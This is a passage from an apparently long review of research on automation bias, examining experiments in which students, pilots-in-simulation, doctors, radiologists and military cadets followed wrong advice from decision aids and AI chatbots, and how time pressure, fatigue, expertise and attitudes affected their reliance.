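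The 7 per cent figure understates how readily people gave way in one respect, because most of the 560 cases offered no opportunity to do so, and in many the AI was right or the person was already wrong. It overstates the problem in another respect, because people whose estimates were off by about 14 points on average would sometimes have crossed the 25 per cent line by chance, and nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. A pathologist who estimated 22 per cent one week might say 28 two weeks later.

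Time pressure did not change the number of these reversals. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that it made them more serious, because the average error was 8 points larger under time pressure. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. The difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Earlier experiments on time pressure disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, in which time pressure made people depend more on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. When people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, they stayed closer to its prediction when they had less time, but in a study of consumers judging prices, time had no effect on anchoring. The results may depend on whether the advice saves time. Using an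 estimate shown beside a picture is quicker than making one's own. Advice that arrives separately, or needs interpreting, takes time that a hurried person may prefer to spend on the case. A countdown also only roughly imitates the pressure on a pathologist, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

### Fatigue

Fatigue could also either increase or decrease reliance on an aid. Tired people have less energy for checking it, but they may be more careful if they know they are tired. Very few experiments have tested which happens, and they measured different things.

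Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) compared people using a decision aid when rested and when short of sleep. The aid still helped them when they were short of sleep, and they paid more attention to its possible failures than when they were rested. They seem to have made up for their tiredness by concentrating on that part of the work. This may not hold in ordinary work, where nobody is observing them and they may have lost sleep several nights in a row.

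In 2012 Neubauer and colleagues studied whether tired people are more likely to choose automation. Some participants could switch on full automation during a monotonous 35-minute drive in a simulator. Those who were tired beforehand were more likely to use it, but having it available did not relieve their fatigue. When the automation became unavailable and an emergency followed, drivers who had been given the option were slower to steer than drivers who had not.

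The two experiments are compatible, since people can hand over a task because they are tired and still check the automation carefully. The sleep-deprived people had a demanding task that gave them information to check, whereas the drivers had almost nothing to do. A long, monotonous drive is itself tiring, and a tired driver who turns on the automation for relief then has even less to do. That could explain why the drivers did worse, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of fatigue with the same aid.

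Evidence from real roads is limited because investigators rarely know who was tired. Brookhuis and colleagues report that accident records listed fatigue as a factor in only 0.8 per cent of cases, while detailed investigations put it at 7 to 10 per cent. Drivers seldom admit to having been tired, and there is little evidence of fatigue if they die. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) cites more recent research estimating that drowsiness is involved in as many as one in five fatal crashes. It adds that partial automation may make people more willing to drive when drowsy, but that there is little research on this.

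The camera in Ford's system detects only distraction, not drowsiness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variations in how the driver steers, so it cannot work while the automation is steering. The camera took one photograph of the driver 2 seconds before the San Antonio crash. His head was resting on or near the headrest, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye partly open. The NTSB found no evidence that he was fatigued, and a single photograph cannot show whether a driver is drowsy or just blinking.

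## Why people follow wrong advice

Busy or tired people are less able to check an aid, but people also follow wrong advice when they have the time and information to reject it. They may be saving effort, deferring to an aid they think is more reliable than they are, or leaving part of the job to it. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, making the advice easier to check would help people who are saving effort, but not people who would believe the aid whatever the check showed.

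### Students with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on these errors in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full results. Eighty students each completed eight trials of a simplified flight simulation, and each trial lasted a little over 8 minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Across the eight trials, 100 events needed a button press, about one every 40 seconds.

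Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six, and in six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. It was therefore 94 per cent reliable both in its announcements and in its directives, but it was right in only 88 events. The researchers told these students that the aid made mistakes and that the other instruments never did. The other half had the same instruments but no aid.

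| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. The events were therefore easy to notice for someone watching the instruments, and the aided students were watching them less.

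The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. Of the 39 students in the analysis, 18 followed five or six wrong directives and 10 followed two or fewer, including one who followed none. Skitka does not report a separate score for the unaided students in these six events, because they had no directive to follow, but the overall totals imply that they got all six right.

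The aid still helped overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses in the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer in the 12 where it was wrong. The average loss per event when it was wrong was therefore about four times the average gain when it was right. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared at a reliability of about 80 per cent. Part of the benefit probably came from help in choosing the right button. Unaided students did much worse on events that required the correct response than on unannounced events, where any response counted as noticing the event.

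The aided students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its directives were right. For most of them, the reason for following a wrong directive cannot have been a belief that the aid was infallible. Someone who believes nearly one directive in five is wrong and knows the gauges are always right has a good reason to look at the gauges.

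### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey gave three explanations for automation bias. People avoid mental effort, and an aid's answer saves them from working out their own. They may regard the aid as an authority that is better at analysis than they are. They may also put less effort into a job they share with a machine, as people often do when they share one with other people. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors in watching for flashes on a screen.

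These explanations make different predictions. If people are saving effort, they should make fewer errors when the contradicting information is in front of them. If they are deferring to authority, they should discount that information even when they can see it, and they should follow a machine more readily than a person who gives the same advice. If they are sharing responsibility, adding a second person should help less than expected, and holding someone accountable for the result should reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer errors among students they held accountable for their accuracy.

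After the last trial, the students who had used the aid in the first experiment answered a questionnaire. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Those who said it had made their responses more accurate also made more of both errors (0.59 and 0.44). The answers fit shared responsibility and deference to authority about equally well. But because the questionnaire came after the trials, students who had followed the aid throughout may just have been describing what they did.

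Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them (−0.44), as one would expect. Skitka's text describes this result backwards, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors.

The evidence that people follow wrong advice to save effort is less direct. Students with the aid may have saved effort by checking less, but they found the work as difficult as students without it did, and any improvement in how well they followed the moving target with the joystick was not statistically significant.

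In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid. In each pair, the pilot operated the controls and the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events. Skitka found no significant difference between the number missed by pairs and by people working alone. One possible explanation is that each member of a pair left some of the watching to the other, though the co-pilots' multiplication may also have kept them from noticing events.

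Telling students that they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce the number of wrong directives they followed or unannounced events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive didn't either. Students who learned about these two kinds of error, called commission and omission errors, in training followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many unannounced events.

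### When people can see that the aid and the gauges disagree

A student who follows a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. To separate these possibilities, Skitka ran three studies in which students read about a conflict between a computer and gauges and chose which to follow. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Before choosing, the students had to show that they understood which engine each source indicated.

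Each student made 18 choices. The computer was right 50, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, the gauges varied in the same way, and the nearest airport was either close or far away. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so someone with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

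Skitka concluded that people follow wrong directives mainly because they do not check them. If the students had regarded the computer as an authority, they should have favoured it even with the gauge readings in front of them, but on average they did not. Individual students again differed from the average, however. The most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so many students followed one source in 12 of the 18 choices and the other in 6. A paper exercise also lacks the other demands on a pilot's attention, and in practice people seldom know exactly how reliable both sources are.

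In the other two studies, one source indicated a problem and the other showed normal readings. Sixty-nine students imagined a car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting readings of oil pressure, and 61 imagined a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor study, they followed the source that indicated a shutdown in about 68 per cent of choices when it was the computer and about 69 per cent when it was the gauges.

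A preference for action may account for some commission errors in the flight simulation, where the aid always directed students to act and the instruments often indicated that no action was needed. Skitka treats this preference as a bias because students sometimes followed the less reliable source. It can be reasonable when one mistake does more harm than the other, as it was for the inspector who scrapped a brake part that was probably sound.

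The students' choices reflected the possible harm. They were more willing to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, and more willing to shut down the reactor when a leak could have harmed people nearby.

### Checking the evidence and still missing the error

Skitka's simulation recorded which buttons the students pressed but not what they looked at. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin recorded what people checked while supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which controlled oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity. When a fault occurred, an aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Participants could test the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, flow rates and other readings, and the computer logged each display they opened.

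For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to see to confirm the diagnosis and rule out other faults with similar symptoms. This gave them an explicit standard for how much checking was enough, which they needed before they could call anyone complacent. In an invented example, a falling oxygen level could mean a leak, a blocked valve or a faulty sensor, and telling them apart takes four readings. Someone who opens only two before accepting the aid's diagnosis of a leak has done half the necessary checking.

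In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the 24 participants generally checked less information than they needed to fully verify the aid's advice. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least. But many participants who had checked incompletely still avoided the error, so complacency made commission errors more likely, though not inevitable.

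Participants who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked significantly more than those who had only heard that the aid could make them, though they still did not check everything. This fits the results of Skitka's second experiment, in which an instruction to verify had little effect. Both a warning and a failure teach people that the aid can be wrong, but a failure also shows them what accepting a wrong diagnosis is like. In a later experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that failures had a larger effect on how people used the aid than a run of correct diagnoses did. Errors also had the larger effect on trust in the memory test by Yang and colleagues.

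The 2012 experiments also complicate Skitka's conclusion. Some participants made commission errors because they had not opened all the necessary readings, as Skitka would have predicted. Others had opened the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed it. Some of these participants discounted the contradiction, and the rest looked at it without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking but not seeing".

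Skitka's scenario studies could not have revealed this last error, because the students read that the gauges contradicted the computer and then answered a question to show that they had understood this. Someone supervising a real system has to notice the contradiction on their own. If the aid has already diagnosed a leak, a person may open the oxygen graph, see the fall they expected, and not register that a second graph rules out a leak.

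None of the three explanations fits this case very well. The participants opened the readings, so they were not simply saving effort, and they could not have discounted evidence in favour of an authority if they never noticed it. They may instead have skipped the harder mental work of comparing the readings with other possible faults. If so, a log of displays opened, or even a record of eye movements, would overstate how well they had checked.

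### Making it harder to reject a suggestion

One way to test the effort explanation is to change how much work it takes to disagree with an aid without changing the aid. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop*, paying 2,784 people to review figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw 10 tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for a particular year and type of emission, and had to say whether the suggestion was correct. The participants thought an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them to imitate the errors of real language models.

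Half the participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right figure. The researchers scored the last seven tables, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

People who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' age, sex and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues present the drop in rejections as a harm, but in most real uses a larger share of the suggestions would be right. Avoiding mistaken rejections would then matter more, so the requirement might raise accuracy, though it would still let more errors through.

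The participants do not seem to have accepted suggestions at a glance. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with right ones. They also found some kinds of error much more easily than others.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of people who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two digits swapped | 82 per cent |
| Figure from the wrong year or type of emission | about 77 per cent |
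| Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31 per cent |

In one experiment, participants judged whether suggested figures were correct. They could find a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but to find a figure that broke the rules they had to understand the definitions at the bottom of the screen. Only 21 per cent judged one correct suggestion to be correct, because it also depended on a technical distinction. Many people who accepted a wrong figure had probably tried to check it and failed. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without them.

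A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was small, or because the difficulty of the task limited accuracy more than motivation did. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This is weak evidence against a first-failure effect, because nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so those who had not spotted the early errors had nothing to react to.

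Beck and colleagues found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. This fits deference to authority, but they did not manipulate attitudes and measured them in fewer than half of the participants.

### A chatbot that was deliberately wrong

Chatbots make it easy to get a complete answer without doing any of the reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10p. The right answer is 5p, and anyone can find the mistake by adding up the prices, since a 10p ball and a £1.10 bat would cost £1.20.

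In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the others. The results therefore do not depend on how good the model was at puzzles.

| Condition | Correct answers |
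|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8 per cent |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0 per cent |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5 per cent |

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give without help. Having the chatbot available lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on people who did not open it, accuracy among those who did must have fallen by about 27 points. So out of every 100 times that people consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, they took its answer about 80 times but lost a right answer only about 27 times. Most of the other times they took its answer, they would have been wrong anyway.

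By the same reasoning, correct answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points among the people who consulted it. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. Access raised their confidence more than this small gain justified. They rated it at 77 per cent on average, while people without the chatbot rated theirs at 65 per cent.

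Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. The experiments recorded that people adopted wrong answers, but not what they were thinking. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading it. Adopting the answers was not obviously careless, since nothing in the first experiment told people that the chatbot was often wrong, and they may have been used to chatbots that were usually right. But the puzzles were easy to check, so people who cared about the result had little reason not to check the answers.

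In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. The limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often, as it might have if they were following it to save effort. Participants with the limit opened the chatbot on 50 per cent of puzzles and adopted 72 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 54 and 75 per cent for those without it. Asking a chatbot also takes time, which may have made it less appealing to people with the limit.

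The time limit lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot. On the one puzzle that everyone had to solve alone, accuracy was 47 per cent without the limit and 33 per cent with it. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot was right, and from 20 to 12 per cent on puzzles where it was wrong. The difference between the two kinds of puzzle was about 60 points with or without the limit, so the limit did not make people's accuracy depend more on whether the chatbot was right.

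The third experiment gave 238 of its 450 participants money for each right answer and told them at once whether each answer was correct.

| Measure | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the one puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4 per cent | 64.2 per cent |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5 per cent | 81.0 per cent |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
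| Wrong answers rejected after consulting it | 20.0 per cent | 42.3 per cent |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often and adopted slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without ending it. But people also became much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with their accuracy alone, wrong chatbot answers lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points without rewards and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but it gives no sign that wrong answers did less damage when people tried harder. People may have rejected more wrong answers because they could solve more of the puzzles.

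Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. This matters for explaining the errors because money makes effort more worthwhile, while feedback also weakens the chatbot's authority by showing people that it makes mistakes. In the annotation experiment, a bonus without feedback had no effect, but only the top tenth of participants received it and the task was harder to check.

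### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Doctors face the same problem with more at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources.

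Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unchanged recommendations and 73.3 per cent with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

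The 14-point difference is an average over six patients, only three of whom had faulty recommendations. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the three where they occurred. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted the chatbot, so the effect on a doctor who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger. The doctors' training did not protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without it.

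Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from any source misleads people. A doctor who receives a mistaken opinion from a senior colleague, or reads an error in a textbook, will also tend to do worse. The trial shows that errors in the recommendations lowered scores, but not that doctors gave them more weight because they came from a machine. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions, so the researchers would have to show that the technology mattered.

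The right comparison would be with doctors who receive identically worded recommendations from a human colleague. This would take four groups, with correct or faulty recommendations from either a chatbot or a colleague. If the planted errors lowered scores by 14 points whichever source the doctors believed they came from, the problem would be bad advice in general. If they lowered scores by 14 points when they came from a chatbot and 6 when they came from a colleague, the extra 8 would be due to the machine. Such a trial would need many more than 44 doctors, because it compares the sizes of two uncertain effects.

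The trial's control group had correct advice, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice gave the other doctors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between a right and a wrong chatbot was about 40 points, and 25 of those were the benefit of a right answer. If the doctors were similar, nearly two-thirds of the 14 points would come from missing that help. To measure how much worse the faulty recommendations made doctors than they would have been alone, the trial would have needed a fifth group that got no recommendations.

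Other experiments suggest that the source of advice can matter. In a weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. But that advice was good, and people may turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, as Dietvorst's participants did.

The objection also applies to Skitka's first experiment. Skitka concludes that missing unannounced events is unique to work with automation, because students without the aid hardly ever missed them. But those students had to watch the instruments themselves, while the others had an aid monitoring them. A fallible human lookout might have had the same effect. Testing this would require a third group of students, helped by a person who called out events and missed the same six as the aid.

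The planted errors did damage under either explanation, so the explanation matters less to a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot than to one choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, training about AI systems should help. If they defer to any plausible diagnosis, they may need to write down their own before seeing anyone else's, whether from a chatbot or a consultant.

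## Experience, self-confidence and attitude: differences between people

People who use the same aid for the same task can behave very differently. In one block of a monitoring experiment, up to half of a group caught none of the automation's failures, while others caught many. An average can hide these differences. If half of a group catch no failures and the other half catch two-thirds of them, the average is 33 per cent, although nobody scored 33 per cent. The students in Skitka's first experiment differed almost as widely in how many wrong directives they followed.

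Some of this variation is luck. If a block contains only two failures and everyone has a one-in-three chance of catching each, 44 per cent of people will catch neither. The rest may come from lasting traits, which an employer could test for, or from skill and knowledge, which people can acquire.

### A questionnaire for complacency

In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale to measure how likely a person is to become complacent about automation. According to Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), people rate 20 statements on a five-point scale, including one that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. The researchers gave the scale to 139 students and found that the answers fell into five groups: general views of automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Another 175 students gave similar results.

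The scale therefore produces consistent answers, but its scores are only weakly linked to monitoring. Among people with high scores, higher scores went with poorer detection of failures (a correlation of about −0.42) and accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in detection. There was no such link among people with low scores.

Prinzel and colleagues tested the scale again in 2001. Forty students monitored an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Those who scored above the median were worse at monitoring than those below it, and Prinzel and colleagues concluded that personality affects whether someone becomes complacent. But the high scorers were also worse at tracking, which was not automated. If they had left the monitoring to the machine, they should have had more attention for tracking and done it better.

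A simpler explanation is that they paid less attention to everything. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people get bored, and at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey were more cautious about the role of personality.

Later questionnaires about people's general tendency to trust automation have had mixed results. This tendency did not predict how much the Army aviators used automation. Kahn and colleagues asked military cadets and young civilians how far they agreed with seven statements about AI, and the scores did not predict who would follow an AI system's wrong advice. Other studies found a link, including Beck, Eckman and colleagues' study on greenhouse gas figures. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more and reasoned less well were more likely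 to adopt a chatbot's wrong answers.

These two studies were much larger than the one with 17 aviators, so they could detect weaker links. A general tendency to trust probably has some effect, but too little to predict which people will misuse a particular aid. For example, someone who rightly thinks cash machines save time may still check a doubtful engine warning.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

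Skill at the task makes a clearer difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

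| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderate | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Most | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, moderate experience helped little. The most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

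The experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The least experienced radiologists might have misread many of the 12 difficult cases without advice. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans. They read the scans both with and without AI software, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm.

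| | Three least experienced | Three most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found without the software | 69 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Aneurysms found with it | 100 per cent | 97 per cent |
| False findings rated "certainly not present" without the software | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same with it | 7 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Both the benefit and the harm were concentrated among the junior radiologists. Of 36 chances to find an aneurysm, they found 25 without the software and all 36 with it, but they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for false findings, instead of 9. Finding 11 more aneurysms seems worth 12 unnecessary scans, because a burst aneurysm can kill or disable. The balance would be less favourable in ordinary practice, where only about 2 per cent of people have an aneurysm and false findings would outnumber true ones. The most experienced radiologists gained mainly in speed,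 taking about 118 seconds per scan instead of 154. With only three people at each level, one unusually cautious radiologist could have changed a group's result.

The evidence from other specialties is weaker. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether children described in real case notes needed an autism evaluation. When an AI system gave wrong advice, trainees were right in none of 4 decisions and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. With correct advice, trainees were right in 11 of 16 and trained clinicians in 9 of 16. This fits the pattern in radiology, but if training made no difference, trained clinicians would still have made all four of the correct decisions after wrong advice about one time in 14. The notes for one of the two cases with wrong advice also included the diagnosis by mistake.

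Less experienced people do not benefit from every aid. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, with feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students reading X-rays that showed an abnormality.

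Juniors often have good reason to follow an aid more than experts do, because they are less likely to be right when they disagree with it. Experts are more likely to reject correct advice, as the experienced dermatologists usually did.

Doctors also sometimes follow advice they do not believe. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the software even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that radiology residents reading breast images changed their recommendation for the patient to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4 per cent of the cases where they had rated the image correctly. More experience of reading images would not necessarily prevent this.

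### Knowledge of AI

People who are unskilled at a task may still know a lot about AI. To find out how knowledge of AI affects reliance, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

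Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, which reflected how much people had heard or read about AI, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise and fall to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

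The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not whether they were right to. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing should accept any advice that seems better than a coin toss, so changing their answer 25 per cent of the time could be too little. The high end of the curve is also uncertain, because few people had high scores. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

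Another result from Horowitz and Kahn is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. They looked at cases where people changed their answer after advice, either correcting a wrong answer on right advice or giving up a right answer on wrong advice. Among people who had done poorly in practice, corrections made up about 50 per cent of these changes for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

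The survey also supports the link between self-confidence and reliance. People who got all five practice rounds wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures ability, and people who are better at a task have good reason to change their answers less often.

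The effect of attitudes was less clear. Horowitz and Kahn write that people with a more positive view of AI were more likely to trust its recommendations. But in the models that also included people's background in AI, those with more positive views changed their answers slightly less often, or there was no clear difference.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include rounds where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model estimated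 the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Their greater skill may have made them more willing to keep their own answers, but a clear difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes, age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing as when they read that it was still in testing. The civilians responded almost equally to both descriptions.

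Cadets appeared to reject right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that what made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. The way the rounds were counted makes this doubtful. Each person had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds for the civilians and 520 for the cadets. The reported totals are close to these numbers, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed would count as rejecting its advice. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because people had to change their answer to count as following it.

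The comparison also cannot show that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets all came from one academy, and only 45 per cent of those invited took part. They scored higher on knowledge of AI, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The test covered only commission errors, because participants never had to notice a problem that the aid had missed.

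### Age

Age made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers in Horowitz and Kahn's survey of people aged 18 to 93. The estimated effect per year of age rounds to zero at three decimal places, so a 50-year age gap would change the rate by less than 2.5 percentage points. Women changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often than men.

The survey used a short task with one piece of advice at a time, so it cannot show whether older people find it harder to monitor automation while doing several other things. The clinical experiments cannot separate the effects of age and experience. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced radiologists were 26 to 30 years old and the most experienced were 36 to 50. To measure the effect of age, researchers would have to compare younger and older people who are equally skilled.

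### How using an aid can change its user

Skill and self-confidence can also change as people use an aid. Someone who lets an aid do a task gets less practice and may become worse at the task. If they notice, their self-confidence falls, which gives them more reason to use the aid next time.

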